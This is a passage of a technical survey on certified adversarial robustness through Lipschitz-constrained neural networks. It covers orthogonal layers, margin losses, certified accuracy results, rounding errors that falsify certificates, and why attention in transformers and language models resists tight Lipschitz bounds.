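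- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pulls W towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. One choice is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which for a 2 × 2 matrix θ is a rotation by an angle equal to the difference between its off-diagonal entries. Another is Björck's iteration, which replaces W by W(3I − WᵀW)/2 and so moves each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the values are 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.
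- The optimiser moves only among orthogonal matrices, by multiplying W by a small rotation at each step.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. A Fourier transform splits a convolution into one small matrix per frequency, and a program can orthogonalise each matrix, but this requires complex arithmetic. LipNeXt avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all lengths only if its filter has a single non-zero entry of 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image. LipNeXt's layers therefore mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shift some of them by one pixel and mix them back.

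LipNeXt uses the third approach for its weights. Because each rotation is small, a few terms of the series for the matrix exponential are enough. The leftover errors accumulate, so the program resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

### Why ReLU wastes the bound

ReLU doesn't preserve length, because it sets negative inputs to zero. This can make the product of the layers' spectral norms a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of the two weight matrices then has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2.

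No other choice of weights in a two-layer ReLU network gets the bound down to 1. Suppose both layers have norm 1, the first multiplies x by the entries of a vector u, and the second sums the ReLU outputs with weights v. For positive x, the slope is the sum of uᵢvᵢ over the units that are on. Since u and v have length 1, the slope can reach 1 only if u = v. For negative x, it can reach −1 only if u = −v. These conditions contradict each other, so the network must either have a larger bound or compute a flatter function.

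Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove a more general limit, with distances measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Along a line, the sizes of all the changes in a ReLU network's slope, plus the sizes of its slopes at the two ends, add up to at most twice the product bound. For a zigzag with nine folds and slopes of 1 and −1, this total is 20, so the product bound is at least 10 although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

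GroupSort removes this obstacle. It divides a layer's units into small groups and sorts the values within each group, so every value is kept. To compute |x| with groups of two, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is also 1.

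Brau and colleagues report that Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function. But the proof doesn't use Euclidean distance, and the extension to the Euclidean case isn't immediate.

ReLU can also work in a suitable residual network. The block x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, whereas the usual rule for shortcuts gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3. Layers that generalise this block provably have a constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues report a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

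### Training on the certified margin

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have margins so small that its certificates are useless, so the loss has to reward a large certified radius.

Tsuzuku and colleagues did this in 2018 by subtracting √2 · L · ε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, where ε is the target radius and L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This trains the network as if an attacker had already reduced the correct class's margin by the largest amount the bound allows.

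GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, adds an output that stands for "not certified". Its logit is the second-highest class logit plus √2 · L · ε. The network certifies a prediction at radius ε exactly when this extra output does not have the highest logit. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs, and the extra one is never the correct label.

The cat photograph has logits of 7.1, 4.3 and 1.0, with L = 10. At a target radius of 0.5, the extra logit is 4.3 + 7.07, or about 11.4, which exceeds the "cat" logit and gives a loss of about 4.3. Multiplying all the original logits by 10 also multiplies L by 10, and the loss rises to about 43, whereas under plain cross-entropy the same rescaling cut the loss to almost zero. Training on an uncertified example therefore favours a wider margin relative to L. Once an example is certified, scaling up the logits lowers its loss again,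 so GloRo leaves some incentive to scale them up unless the architecture fixes L.

Later losses target margins more selectively. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the required margin to the rival class that is close. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, reduce the influence of examples whose margins are already large, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

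Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary 56-layer residual network with a 1-Lipschitz one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance.

### Penalising the simple bound until it becomes tight

Kuang and colleagues tighten the product bound without orthogonal layers. They leave the weight matrices unconstrained and penalise the bound itself. They argue that when a network has more weights than it needs, its bound can usually be lowered without changing the function it computes.

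Minimising the product bound provably makes it exact for a chain of square matrices whose product must be the identity. The true Lipschitz constant of the chain is 1, and the bound reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. Real networks have activation functions, so the argument is only a guide for them.

They chose their activation function to keep the remaining looseness small. Each unit maps a number x to both cos x and sin x. The squares of their slopes, −sin x and cos x, sum to 1, so a small change in x always produces a change of the same size in the pair. The network also needs no biases, because sin(x + b) is a weighted sum of cos x and sin x. Shifting a wave therefore means changing the weights, which the product bound takes into account.

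Training minimises the cross-entropy plus μ times the product bound. Periodically, the program multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target. If the bound is 20 and the target is 10, μ doubles.

On MNIST, Kuang and colleagues compared their method with four kinds of constrained ReLU layer at ten targets between 10 and 100. Theirs reached the lowest training loss at seven of the ten. Convex potential layers, which are residual blocks of the x − 2·ReLU(x) type, did better at the three tightest. These are some of the losses:

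| Target for L | Sandwich layers | Convex potential layers | Penalised bound, ReLU | Penalised bound, cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Replacing ReLU with cosine and sine helped most at intermediate targets. It cut the loss sixfold at a target of 10, about twelvefold at 27.8, and less than twofold at 100. At 100, even the ReLU version beat all four alternatives, so most of the improvement there came from penalising the simple bound.

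These differences in loss have only a small effect on certificates, because a loss of ℓ corresponds to a margin of roughly log(1/ℓ). At a target of 100, the margins are about 18.6 for the new method and 17.7 for Sandwich layers, an advantage of 5%. The target matters far more, since the same estimate gives the new method a certified radius of about 0.13 at a target of 100 and 0.53 at 10, in the units of the network's inputs. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, but Kuang and colleagues don't report certified accuracy. MNIST is also too easy to show whether the method would help on ImageNet.

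They also trained autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a learned norm. These autoencoders had 12–24% lower reconstruction error than principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other constrained networks, including two with sorting activations, did appreciably better than the linear method. So even when an architecture can provably represent every 1-Lipschitz function, training may not find a good one.

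### The best certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The table gives the best deterministic results from Hu and colleagues and those of BRONet, the 2025 network by Lai and colleagues. For comparison, an ordinary ResNet18 classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and an ordinary ResNet50 about 76% of ImageNet validation images.

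| Data set | Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ordinary network's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 95% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 76% |
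| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 76% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 76% |

A radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 steps in one pixel value, or of one step in each of 1,296 values. It is about 25 times the largest radius, 0.0057, that the global formula could give the ordinary ResNet18 on ImageNet at a margin of 10, so these certificates are far from vacuous. They are still modest, since even 108/255, or 0.42, is less than the Euclidean radius of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for attacks on CIFAR-10.

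The CIFAR-10 networks in the table were trained on extra images from a generative model. Without them, the best LipNeXt network had a clean accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at radius 36/255. The best certified accuracy at that radius in 2021, also without generated images, was about 63%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size would require doubling the data again.

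On ImageNet, accuracy is the larger problem. LipNeXt has two billion parameters, about 80 times as many as ResNet50, but its accuracy is 19 percentage points lower. The two ImageNet rows for LipNeXt are separately trained networks of the same size, and clean accuracy is another 16 points lower for the one trained for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255. By 2022, randomised smoothing had already certified more than twice LipNeXt's share of ImageNet test images at radius 1, though its guarantee is statistical and it needs many runs per image.

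Depth no longer inflates the bound when networks are trained with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Hu and colleagues trained such networks on 400 ImageNet classes, keeping the width the same and varying the depth from 8 to 128 blocks. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.4% at 8 blocks to 26.9% at 64, then stayed level. Increasing the width helped more. At 32 blocks, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. The ImageNet networks have therefore not reached the limit of what larger models can do.

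### Does a small constant limit what a network can learn?

Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that Lipschitz methods had limits in what they could represent, but they didn't think small Lipschitz constants were the problem. They showed that if every pair of training examples with different labels is more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies all of them correctly with a certified radius of c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away, which would allow a radius of about 2.3.

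Their networks fell far short of this. They trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on MNIST while penalising its product bound. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but after that it only reduced accuracy. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on the test images, which suggests underfitting rather than overfitting. Extra layers helped only a little. They attributed the weak certificates to the combination of ReLU and the product bound, and the zigzag theorem supports this explanation.

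Béthune and colleagues reply that a constant of 1 does not reduce accuracy, because dividing any classifier's logits by its Lipschitz constant L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decisions. They attribute the poor results in earlier work to the loss. In the example with inputs at −1 and 1, a function with slope 1 outputs −1 and 1, so its cross-entropy is 0.31 even though both predictions are right and as robust as possible. Such easy examples keep contributing to the gradient, and minimising the loss can mean misclassifying a few hard examples to widen the margins of the rest.

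The remedy is to multiply the logits by a temperature τ inside the loss. With τ = 10, the loss in this example falls to 0.00005, and training can concentrate on harder examples. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without shortcuts, batch normalisation or dropout.

This settles the question of accuracy in principle, but it does not change the certified radius, because dividing the network by L also divides the margin by L. The division also requires the true L, which nobody can compute for a large network. Dividing by the product bound instead makes the function much flatter than necessary, which is the loss Huster and colleagues described.

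Béthune and colleagues prove a stronger result. For any two-class decision boundary, the signed distance to the boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions, and its certificates equal the true distances. So a 1-Lipschitz function can be accurate and have tight certificates. But the theorem doesn't establish how to learn that function from examples, or how far the boundary lies from the images. If an accurate classifier's boundary passes close to most images, its certified radii there will be small no matter how well we represent it.

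They also find that a high temperature τ favours accuracy, while a low τ favours large certificates. They prove that the classifier with the largest average certificate can be wrong on almost half of its inputs, even when the classes don't overlap. The 88.2% figure is therefore not an answer to the objection about certificates unless it comes with a radius.

The later results support both sides in part. Length-preserving activations and orthogonal layers removed the limit that Huster and colleagues proved, and LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to an ordinary network's. Yet its certified accuracy falls from 81.7% to 55.8% as the radius triples, and even the tripled radius is far below the 2.3 that the distances between images would allow. Training on generated images raised certified accuracy by six points in a network of fixed size, so part of the shortfall comes from having too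 few training examples.

### When a proof in real numbers fails in a computer

All these certificates assume exact numbers, so rounding or a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant can make them false. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. For the matrix diag(3, 1) and a starting vector of (0.1, 1), the first four estimates are 1.04, 1.29, 2.14 and 2.83, all below the true norm of 3.

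Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then replaces W by WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and takes the square root of the new Frobenius norm. Squaring makes the largest singular value dominate. For diag(3, 1), whose spectral norm is 3, the estimates are 3.16, 3.009 and 3.00006, all valid upper bounds. Their verified program computes these estimates with exact fractions, which is safe but slow.

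Mistakes in the final check can be just as harmful. Tobler and colleagues found that the GloRo software certified outputs at every radius if their logits were all equal. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes all the logits zero, and the researchers confirmed that this attack works on networks for three image data sets.

Computing certificates with exact fractions doesn't help if the network itself runs in rounded arithmetic. Murray's attack with large, cancelling biases works because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, so the hidden layer loses much of the detail that decides the class. In a version of this attack on a CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates for ordinary test images, 7.9% of those issued, were false.

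Murray's repair keeps the constant for the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. To certify a radius ε, the margin over each rival must exceed

L · ε + E,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two logits. E limits the total effect of rounding on that difference, both at the image itself and at any input within ε of it. E doesn't shrink to zero with ε, so a prediction with a very small margin gets no certificate at any radius.

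The method calculates E by tracking the error from layer to layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives and adds rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers it handles. The method also checks that no number can become too large for the format. Measurements from running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment can tighten E. Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, with its rounding errors accounted for, replaces the slow calculation in exact fractions.

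The resulting certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and took milliseconds per input. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where the 64-bit measurements recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified.

Murray tested only fully connected networks, all much smaller than LipNeXt. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a relative rounding error of up to about 0.4%. Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz constant of 1 then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training. If rounding left each of 32 layers with a norm of 1.004 instead of 1, the true bound would be 1.14, and every certified radius computed with a constant of 1 would be 14% too large.

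## What happens in transformers and language models?

Transformers are harder to certify than convolutional networks because standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Limiting the size of its inputs makes the constant finite, but the bounds on it are usually enormous. Language models trained to have a small bound have so far lost much of their accuracy. Even a small bound may not guarantee robustness to replacing a single word. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

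### Why attention has no finite constant

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of N tokens, each a vector of numbers. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is usually a square patch. Self-attention lets each token use information from the others. It multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. For each token, it takes the dot product of its query with every key and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs with a fourth matrix.

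An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. In attention, the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights, so the output can change faster when the inputs are larger.

For example, if three tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and every learned matrix is 1, the first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. Raising the first token slightly to δ changes its scores for the other two to δs and −δs, which shifts weight from −s to s. The output rises by about δ(2s² + 1)/3. The slope is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100, and it keeps growing with s, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

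Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of two or more tokens. When one token is zero, the slope of its output includes a term proportional to the variance of the inputs, which has no upper limit. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't change this.

They also propose a version of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and computes both with the same matrix. In the three-token example, the weights of the distant tokens then shrink as e^(−s²), much faster than s² grows, so the slope stays bounded.

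This change had little effect on accuracy in a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the best test loss was 1.008, compared with 1.017 for standard attention. The modified model also trained stably with 18 layers, while the standard one failed beyond 10. Dividing each attention block by its Lipschitz bound raised the loss of a two-layer model to 1.246, compared with 1.061 for standard attention, but with 16 layers the loss fell to 1.029. These experiments constrained only the attention blocks, so they don't give a small bound for the whole network.

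### What bounded inputs restore

Before applying its learned scale and shift, layer normalisation limits the length of each token's vector to about the square root of its number of entries. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on inputs bounded in this way. Kim and colleagues warn that this is of little use without a tight bound, because the constant may still be very large.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that on bounded inputs the constant grows at most in proportion to √N, and that this rate is tight for reasonable sequence lengths. If no token is longer than R, one head has a constant of at most

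√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4N + 1) + N),

where A is W_Q·W_Kᵀ/√d.

The growth with N occurs because many tokens can attend to the same one. If every token puts all its attention weight on the first token, moving that token's value moves all N outputs by the same distance, so the whole output, taken as one long vector, moves √N times that distance.

This growth eventually stops if the inputs are bounded. If every score lies between −s and s, no token can receive a weight above e^(2s)/N, so no single token can dominate a long enough sequence. For very long sequences, Castin and colleagues give matching upper and lower bounds that don't depend on N. But for scores between −10 and 10, the limit on a single token's weight takes effect only in sequences longer than e²⁰ (about 490 million) tokens.

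The formula gives large numbers even for modest weights. A vision transformer might have 196 patches, with 768 numbers per patch and 64 per query. Layer normalisation then gives R = √768, or about 28. If W_Q, W_K and W_V all have a spectral norm of 1, the bound for one head is about 4,700, and a chain of 12 such layers gives about 10⁴⁴.

A transformer that normalises the input to every block has a finite global Lipschitz constant, but the product bound on that constant is too large to be useful. Layer normalisation can amplify a small change by a factor of 316 when an example's activations are nearly equal, and a 12-layer transformer usually has 24 of these layers inside its blocks. Including them raises the product bound above 10¹⁰⁰, even when every weight matrix has norm 1.

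### How steep attention is at real inputs

Khromov and Singh report that the growth they saw during training in smaller networks also occurs in large ones. For their vision transformer they have only the sampled lower bound, so the experiment can't establish how close that bound is to the true constant.

The steepness at a particular input depends on how attention is distributed. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that the Jacobian norm of one head at an input X is at most

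‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · M).

P is the matrix of attention weights, and M is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian across all tokens. M reaches its maximum of 1/2 when a token's attention is split equally between two tokens. It is close to zero when every token's attention is almost entirely on one token, and it is 1/N when every token's attention is spread evenly across all N tokens. Earlier bounds depended only on the sizes of the inputs and weights, so they had to allow for the worst attention distribution.

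On 5,000 ImageNet images, the new bound was tighter than the earlier ones across the heads and layers of a large vision transformer. But it applies only at a single input. To certify a prediction, we would need to extend it to a ball around the image and carry it through every layer.

Yudin and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that keeps M small. On CIFAR-100, the penalty considerably reduced the measured Jacobian norms of a vision transformer but hardly made it more robust. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. The ordinary network really is fragile at that radius, and this is a bigger problem than the looseness of its bound.

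### Training a transformer with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues redesigned a transformer so that they could calculate a finite bound from its weights, then limited the weights throughout training. They measured a change to a sequence by the largest root-mean-square (RMS) change to any token's vector. In this norm, changing every token by a given amount counts the same as changing only one, so the √N factor disappears.

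They made three main changes to the architecture:

- Attention scores are divided by d instead of √d. Dot products of random vectors have a typical size of √d, but those of perfectly aligned vectors can reach d. If queries, keys and values all have an RMS norm of at most 1, the new scaling gives attention a constant of 1 with respect to the three together. Since a change in the input can alter all three, the output is also divided by 3.
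- Each shortcut takes a weighted average. In a network with 24 blocks, the result is 23/24 of the input plus 1/24 of the block's output. If the block has a constant of 1, the bound stays at 1 instead of doubling.
- Layer normalisation is removed, and the activation function is divided by its steepest slope, 1.1289.

Training also resets the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) to an RMS norm of 1 after every step, and applies spectral normalisation or capping to the other weight matrices. The optimiser is Muon, which limits the size of each update and so makes a cap easier to maintain.

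This worked well in a three-layer model with 2 million parameters. Trained on Shakespeare's text, the model reached a validation loss of 1.29 with a Lipschitz bound below 2. A published baseline had a loss of 1.47, but it used a different optimiser and may not have been carefully tuned.

The results were much worse for a model with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy in this table is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text:

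| Cap on each weight norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

To match the baseline, the redesigned network needed a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The caps did make training more stable, since the same network diverged without them. With the caps, it trained without layer normalisation or the other usual safeguards.

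LipsFormer, an earlier design, replaces each part of a transformer with one that has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it doesn't limit the weights during training. Newhouse and colleagues trained their own version of it on the same text. It reached 30.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 10¹³⁰, both worse than the results for their network with a cap of 8.

### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

The bound takes two passes through the network to calculate. The first limits the size of the activations, starting from embeddings of norm 1. The second multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the blocks, after averaging each with its shortcut. It needs the results of the first pass because attention has a constant of at most

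max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest possible norms of the queries, keys and values.

With a cap of 1, no activation can have a norm above 1 and no block can increase the bound, so it does not grow with depth. The final bound of 10 comes mainly from multiplying the logits by 8.

With a cap of 16 on weight norms, the largest possible activation norm grows from layer to layer. If every weight norm is at the cap, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block can increase activation norms about 47-fold, so they could reach about 10¹⁸ by the last of the 12 layers. Attention multiplies two such norms together, so the last layer alone can contribute a factor of around 10⁴⁰. Roughly calculated, this growth accounts for more than 200 of the 264 orders of magnitude.

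The largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues observed in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, which is strong evidence that the network stays far from this worst case on ordinary text. Comparing 160 with the baseline's 148,480 is less informative, because those figures come from two different networks rather than from one network and its own bound. Small activations don't prove that the network is insensitive to its input, since a function can have small outputs and still change steeply.

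The certificate would still be vacuous even with a guarantee that no activation exceeded 160. Using 160 in the attention formula at every layer, with the weight norms still at 16, gives a bound of about 10⁷⁷. This removes most of the original exponent, but a useful bound would also need to account for how the directions stretched by each layer line up.

### What counts as a small change to text

Text tokens can't change by small steps as pixels can, only be replaced by other tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, and the Lipschitz bound describes changes to those embeddings. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the inputs are bounded because this table is finite. The proof that attention has no global Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't rule out a finite bound for text.

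A certificate covers replacing one token with another only if its radius is at least the distance between their embeddings. If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token embedding, the certificate is vacuous for text, just as one with a radius below 1/255 is for an image file. The radius and the distance must use the same scale, as with pixel values.

The language model's bound of 10 is less useful than it seems because it is measured in the RMS norm. The logits form a vector with about 50,000 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary, so an RMS change of 1 allows a single logit to change by √50,000, or about 224. In the Euclidean norm, the bound on the logits is therefore about 2,240.

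If this model gives the next token a probability of 99%, the margin is at least 4.6. A margin of 4.6 gives a certified radius of 4.6/(√2 × 2,240), or about 0.0015. Two unrelated embeddings of norm 1 are about 1.4 apart, nearly a thousand times that radius. Bounding the difference between each pair of logits directly would enlarge the radius, but probably not by enough to cover an ordinary token replacement. The certificate would still limit what an attacker could do by altering the embeddings directly.

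A larger radius would protect against every combination of replacements within it, including simultaneous replacements at every position. But distance between embeddings is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" might change the embeddings less than rewording a whole sentence, even though only the first reverses the meaning. Insertions are even harder to cover because they shift every later token to a new position, so a certificate for small changes at fixed positions doesn't apply to a prompt with an extra paragraph of instructions.

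It also matters whether a bound covers changes to the surrounding text. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer whose output for a token has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to that token when the rest of the sequence is fixed. Each attention layer achieves this by taking a step small enough for the range of its inputs. The constant with respect to the rest of the sequence is finite but can depend on the range of inputs and the network's design. This second constant is the relevant one for prompt attacks, because an attacker who edits a prompt usually changes the context in which the model predicts the next token.

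A certificate for one prediction doesn't cover a whole reply. If the model always chooses the most likely token, the reply is guaranteed to stay the same only if every token in it has a large enough margin, so the smallest margin in a 200-token reply determines the radius for the whole reply. If one token changes, the model predicts every later token from different text, and the rest of the reply can be completely different. A reply that is guaranteed to stay the same can still be false or harmful.

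For very small edits, we can check every case without a Lipschitz bound. A prompt of 20 tokens has about a million versions with one token replaced, and running the model on all of them gives an exact answer. With two tokens replaced, there are about 475 billion, so a proof that covers many edits at once would still be valuable.
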